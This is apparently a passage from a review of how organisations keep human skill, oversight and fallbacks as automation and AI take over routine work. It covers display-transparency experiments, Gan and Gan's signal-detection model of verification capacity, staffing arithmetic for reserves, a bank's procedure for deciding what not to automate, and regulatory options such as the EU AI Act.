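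The review offers almost no evidence that adaptive automation prevents deskilling. None of the 35 studies measured skill over the long term. Only two tested people on the manual task afterwards, and one found no difference while the other found a slight decline. Handing a task back to operators for short periods is a promising way to keep them alert during a shift, but it has not been shown to replace regular practice.

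### Making automation visible and controllable

Even an alert and skilled operator needs to see what the automation is doing. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear simulator. In the first two, crews performed better when displays showed the activity of controllers, interlocks, protection systems and other automation that works on individual parts of the plant. In the third, the automation carried out whole procedures and had its own displays, and the benefit did not appear.

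One possible reason for the difference is that a controller does one thing, so a display can show its target and current action at a glance. Software working through a procedure takes many steps for reasons that depend on the state of the whole plant, and a crew may need to study the display to follow it. The experiments did not test this explanation. They support showing operators what local automation is doing, but they give designers of AI agents little reason to assume that displaying an agent's activity will be enough.

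The word "transparency" can mislead designers because it can describe two different kinds of automation. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, distinguish automation whose workings people can see from automation that people don't notice. They argue that Boeing deliberately designed MCAS to go unnoticed, and cite correspondence between its developers and the regulator. Hiding a function reduces what pilots must learn and monitor, which helps as long as the function works. On the 737 MAX, crews had to counteract a system they did not know existed.

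Skraaning and colleagues also reviewed tests of the best-known design model for showing people what an automated agent is doing. The model adds information to the display in levels, starting with the agent's goals, then its reasons, then the predicted outcomes. More information sometimes improved performance and trust, but it had mostly weak effects on workload and little or no effect on situation awareness. Research teams also put different information at the same level, so their results are hard to combine.

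Visibility is of little use if people can't act on what they see, as Knight Capital's staff discovered. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) discusses how much control people should keep over AI in power grids, transport and other critical infrastructure. It draws on ISO/IEC TS 8200, an international technical specification on how to make an AI system observable, transfer control to a person and verify that the transfer works.

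One proposal would let machines act alone where people are too slow, such as when balancing a power grid within milliseconds. In steady operation, a supervisor could interrupt the machine. For decisions with serious consequences, such as how to restore a failed service, the machine would have to wait for a person's approval, and in a crisis people would set its goals and limits. The proposal offers reasons but no test results. Its weak point is the wait for approval, which can cause its own emergency if many machines request approval at once, as Waymo's cars did in the San Francisco power cut.

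### Spare people and fallbacks that work

To answer a surge of requests, a company needs people who can drop their normal work at short notice. Maintenance planners, instructors and engineers on less urgent projects can all serve as this reserve if they have kept up the relevant skills. Cook and Long's field study of shared staff for computing incidents describes an arrangement of this kind. If one event affects several units at once, however, they will all call on the same people.

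A manual fallback also has to work in the conditions that make it necessary. The 737 MAX's trim wheel did not work for the Ethiopian crew when they needed it. An organisation that lists a fallback in its safety plan should test it in those conditions, such as at full speed, at night, or with many machines needing it at once.

A drill with the automation switched off can show whether staff are able to work without it, and it gives them practice. Suppose a hospital pharmacy turns off its dispensing computer for two hours on a quiet afternoon. The staff may discover that the paper forms are out of date, that only one person remembers how to check a dose by hand, or that the key to a cupboard is held electronically. Each of these problems is easy to fix that afternoon but could be dangerous during a real failure. The drill slows service for two hours, and it carries some risk to patients unless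 the pharmacy keeps the computer ready to restart.

Engineers who run computer services can cause faults on purpose, which they call fault injection. They might shut down one server during working hours to see whether the software moves its traffic elsewhere, whether an alarm reaches the right person, and whether that person knows what to do. They usually start with a small part of the service and keep a way to stop the test, since a mistake can cause a real outage.

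Both methods test only what somebody has thought of. For example, letting ten machine leases expire on purpose would not have revealed the problem that prolonged the AWS outage, because it appeared only when there were too many leases to renew. But a team that often works through deliberate faults may get better at diagnosing faults in general. Researchers could test this by comparing how teams with and without such practice handle a fault that is new to both.

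### Measuring the ability to check

A drill shows whether people can cope on one occasion. Gan and Gan, an economist and an AI safety researcher, propose a way to measure how well people could work without an automated checker and how long that ability would last. Their main example is a team that maintains important software while an analysis program does much of the detailed checking. They define verification capacity as people's skill at detecting a specified kind of error without that program.

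To measure it, an organisation gives its reviewers some cases with known errors and some without, and takes the checker away. It has to count false alarms as well as errors caught, since a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every error. Signal detection theory combines the two numbers into one measure:

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of false alarms)

Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. If reviewers catch 50% of the errors and wrongly reject 5% of the sound cases, d′ is 0 − (−1.645), or 1.645. In this model, the squares of d′ for independent sources of evidence add up, so the reviewers contribute 1.645², or 2.71. If they catch 91.1% of errors with the checker's help and the false-alarm rate stays the same, the total of the squares is 8.96, so the checker contributes 6.25.

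The main result is that a better checker can lead an organisation to keep less human skill, even if its managers foresee the consequences and pay for all the harm. Suppose that, in the formula, training adds one unit to the 2.71 that these reviewers contribute. With a weak checker that contributes 2.25, the extra unit raises the share of errors caught from 72.0% to 78.7%. With a strong checker that contributes 16, it raises the share from 99.6% to 99.7%. When the checker is down, it raises the share from 50% to 61%. As the checker improves, more of the value of training comes from outages, and if outages are rare, the training may not seem worth its cost.

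Gan and Gan simulated organisations that balance the cost of practice and training against the expected harm from errors. The table shows the results after the checker has worked for a long time. False alarms stay at 5% throughout.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught with checker | Errors caught when it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
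| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

With the best checker, reviewers at the start of an outage are only slightly better than people with no special training, who would catch 12.6% of errors. The gap between the organisations then narrows quickly because they all start to retrain. Over a long run that includes outages, the organisation with the best checker still misses fewer errors (8.8%, against 15.0% with the weakest), but it misses more of them during outages (41.3%, against 23.0%).

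Which organisation is preferable depends on whether errors during outages matter more than other errors. A society might accept a few more misspelt invoices when a checker fails, but not a few more unsafe changes to a railway signalling program. When errors during outages matter more, Gan and Gan suggest a floor, a minimum share of errors that people must be able to catch whenever the checker fails. In their simulation, a 50% floor adds nothing to the organisation's costs with the two weaker checkers and about 15% with the best one.

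Instead of relying on people to meet a floor, the organisation could use a second, independent checker or postpone decisions until the first one works again. It could also tell reviewers to be more suspicious. If the organisation with the best checker accepted false alarms on 20% of sound cases during an outage instead of 5%, its reviewers would catch 50.6% of errors instead of 21.5%, but they would also have four times as many false alarms to sort out.

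These figures come from a model with assumed values, so they illustrate a mechanism and do not predict how real organisations will behave. The result also assumes that the checker substitutes for human judgement. Some tools instead make expert judgement more valuable, and a good training programme could cancel the effect. Gan and Gan propose testing the theory by giving teams a checker in random order and repeatedly measuring how well they perform without it. The tests would need to be large. A single test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases could distinguish reviewers who catch half the errors from those who catch 90%, but could not detect a loss of skill as small as the one in a single period of the simulation.

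The framework also covers only kinds of error that somebody has specified and outages that people have recognised. Adaptive capacity includes handling unspecified errors too, so an organisation could pass these tests and still be brittle. Failing them would still be strong evidence that it should not rely on its people as a fallback.

### How many people to keep

A promise to train more people when they are needed does not help until the training is finished. Suppose a company needs 20 people who can run a plant by hand. It loses 15% of them a year through retirement, resignation and transfers, and a replacement takes 18 months to train. If it has no trainees when it discovers the shortage, the number left after 18 months will be

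20 × 0.85^1.5 = 15.7

or about 16. To have 20 left when the first replacements qualify, the company must start with

20 / 0.85^1.5 = 25.5

which means 26 people.

Even 26 may be too few, because 15% is an average. If each person decides independently whether to leave, a company that starts with 26 has about a one in three chance of falling below 20 before help arrives. It would need to start with 30 to be 95% sure of keeping at least 20. If a rival opens a plant nearby and several people leave together, 30 may not be enough either.

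The company can hold a smaller reserve if it trains people continuously. Replacing 15% of 20 people each year takes three recruits, and since each spends 18 months in training, there will usually be four or five trainees. This is cheaper than keeping ten extra qualified people and works well for ordinary turnover, but not if many people leave at once.

The calculation counts people and assumes that those who stay remain competent. If they have done nothing but watch the automation for five years, the company may have 20 certified operators but far fewer who could run the plant. The company therefore has to count its operators and also test how well they perform without the automation.

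### Deciding what not to automate

The remedies described so far assume that the organisation has already decided to automate. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026), from a research laboratory of the Spanish bank Santander, offers a procedure for making that decision role by role. Automating a role must first bring a net benefit of at least 15%. The role then gets a score from 0 to 1 on each of four risks: loss of unwritten knowledge, loss of resilience, exposure to regulation, and loss of trust. A score of 0.70 or more on any of them rules out full automation.

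In one example, a bank would automate invoice entry because the task passes every test. Resolving failures in live computer systems scores 0.82 for loss of resilience, because there is no manual backup and five other automated systems depend on the role. The procedure therefore keeps people in that role, although automating it would save as much money as automating invoice entry.

The procedure also checks for processes that become too automated one step at a time. It adds up the working time of all the steps and gives a warning if at least 80% of it is automated, unless a regulator requires human involvement at some step. This exception is questionable, because a person who is legally required to approve loans may not be able to run the rest of the process if the software fails.

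Nobody has yet validated the weights and thresholds, which Rodríguez Arias and colleagues set by consensus within their laboratory. They are comparing the procedure with past decisions to automate, but had no results when they published. They also have not measured whether two analysts would give the same role the same score. They did find that the thresholds could rise by 14% without changing the outcome in any of their four invented examples, but this does not show that the outcomes were correct.

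One part of the resilience score appears to be reversed. It rates a role as riskier to automate if the role does not currently detect new kinds of threat. A role that does detect them scores about 0.17 lower than an otherwise identical role that does not, although removing it would reduce the organisation's ability to adapt by more. This difference is larger than the 0.12 by which the computer-failure role exceeded the threshold, so it could change a decision. A comparison with real outcomes might have revealed the problem.

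Until such evidence exists, the procedure is most useful as a list of questions that an ordinary cost calculation leaves out. Its exact scores deserve little trust. Gan and Gan's framework is also untested, but an organisation can measure most of the quantities in it, such as how many planted errors its staff catch.

### Who pays for the reserve?

Spare staff, practice and drills cost money every month and seem wasted until something goes wrong. Managers will be tempted to use any reserve for more output, as the law of stretched systems predicts, and more so if other people suffer the harm. In the simulation by Gan and Gan, an organisation that uses the intermediate checker and pays for all the harm from its errors catches 50% of them when the checker first fails, compared with 23% for one that pays for only 30% of the harm.

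Making companies liable for the full harm would strengthen their incentive to keep a reserve but would not guarantee one, because even the organisation that paid for everything let its reviewers' skill decline when it had the best checker. Regulators who want a particular level of readiness have to require it directly. Applying the rule to every company also keeps careful ones from losing business to cheaper rivals.

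They could require several things:

- A minimum amount of practice, as American rules already do for reactor operators and airline pilots. This is easy to audit, but people can put in the hours without learning much.
- A minimum performance without the automation, which a regulator would check with unannounced tests. This is closer to what matters, but good tests are expensive to write and soon become familiar.
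- A maximum wait for a human response during a large disruption. California's 30-second limit for first responders who contact a driverless car company is an example.
- A limit on the size of an operation that depends on its reserve. A robotaxi company, for instance, could add cars only after showing that its staff could handle a fault that affected all of them.

The European Union's AI Act is more general. Once its duties for high-risk systems take effect, organisations that use such systems will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Gan and Gan point out that the law does not specify how those people should stay competent when AI does the routine work, or how anyone should check that they could manage without it during an outage.

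Contracts can fill some of this gap. A hospital that buys an AI service is often promised a certain average availability, but a service that works 99% of the time could be down for 14 minutes every day or for more than three and a half days in a row once a year. Doctors could wait out the short interruptions but would have to work without the service during the long one. The hospital could ask the supplier to limit the length of any single outage, take part in an annual drill, and price the service so that doctors can regularly work without it at no extra cost.
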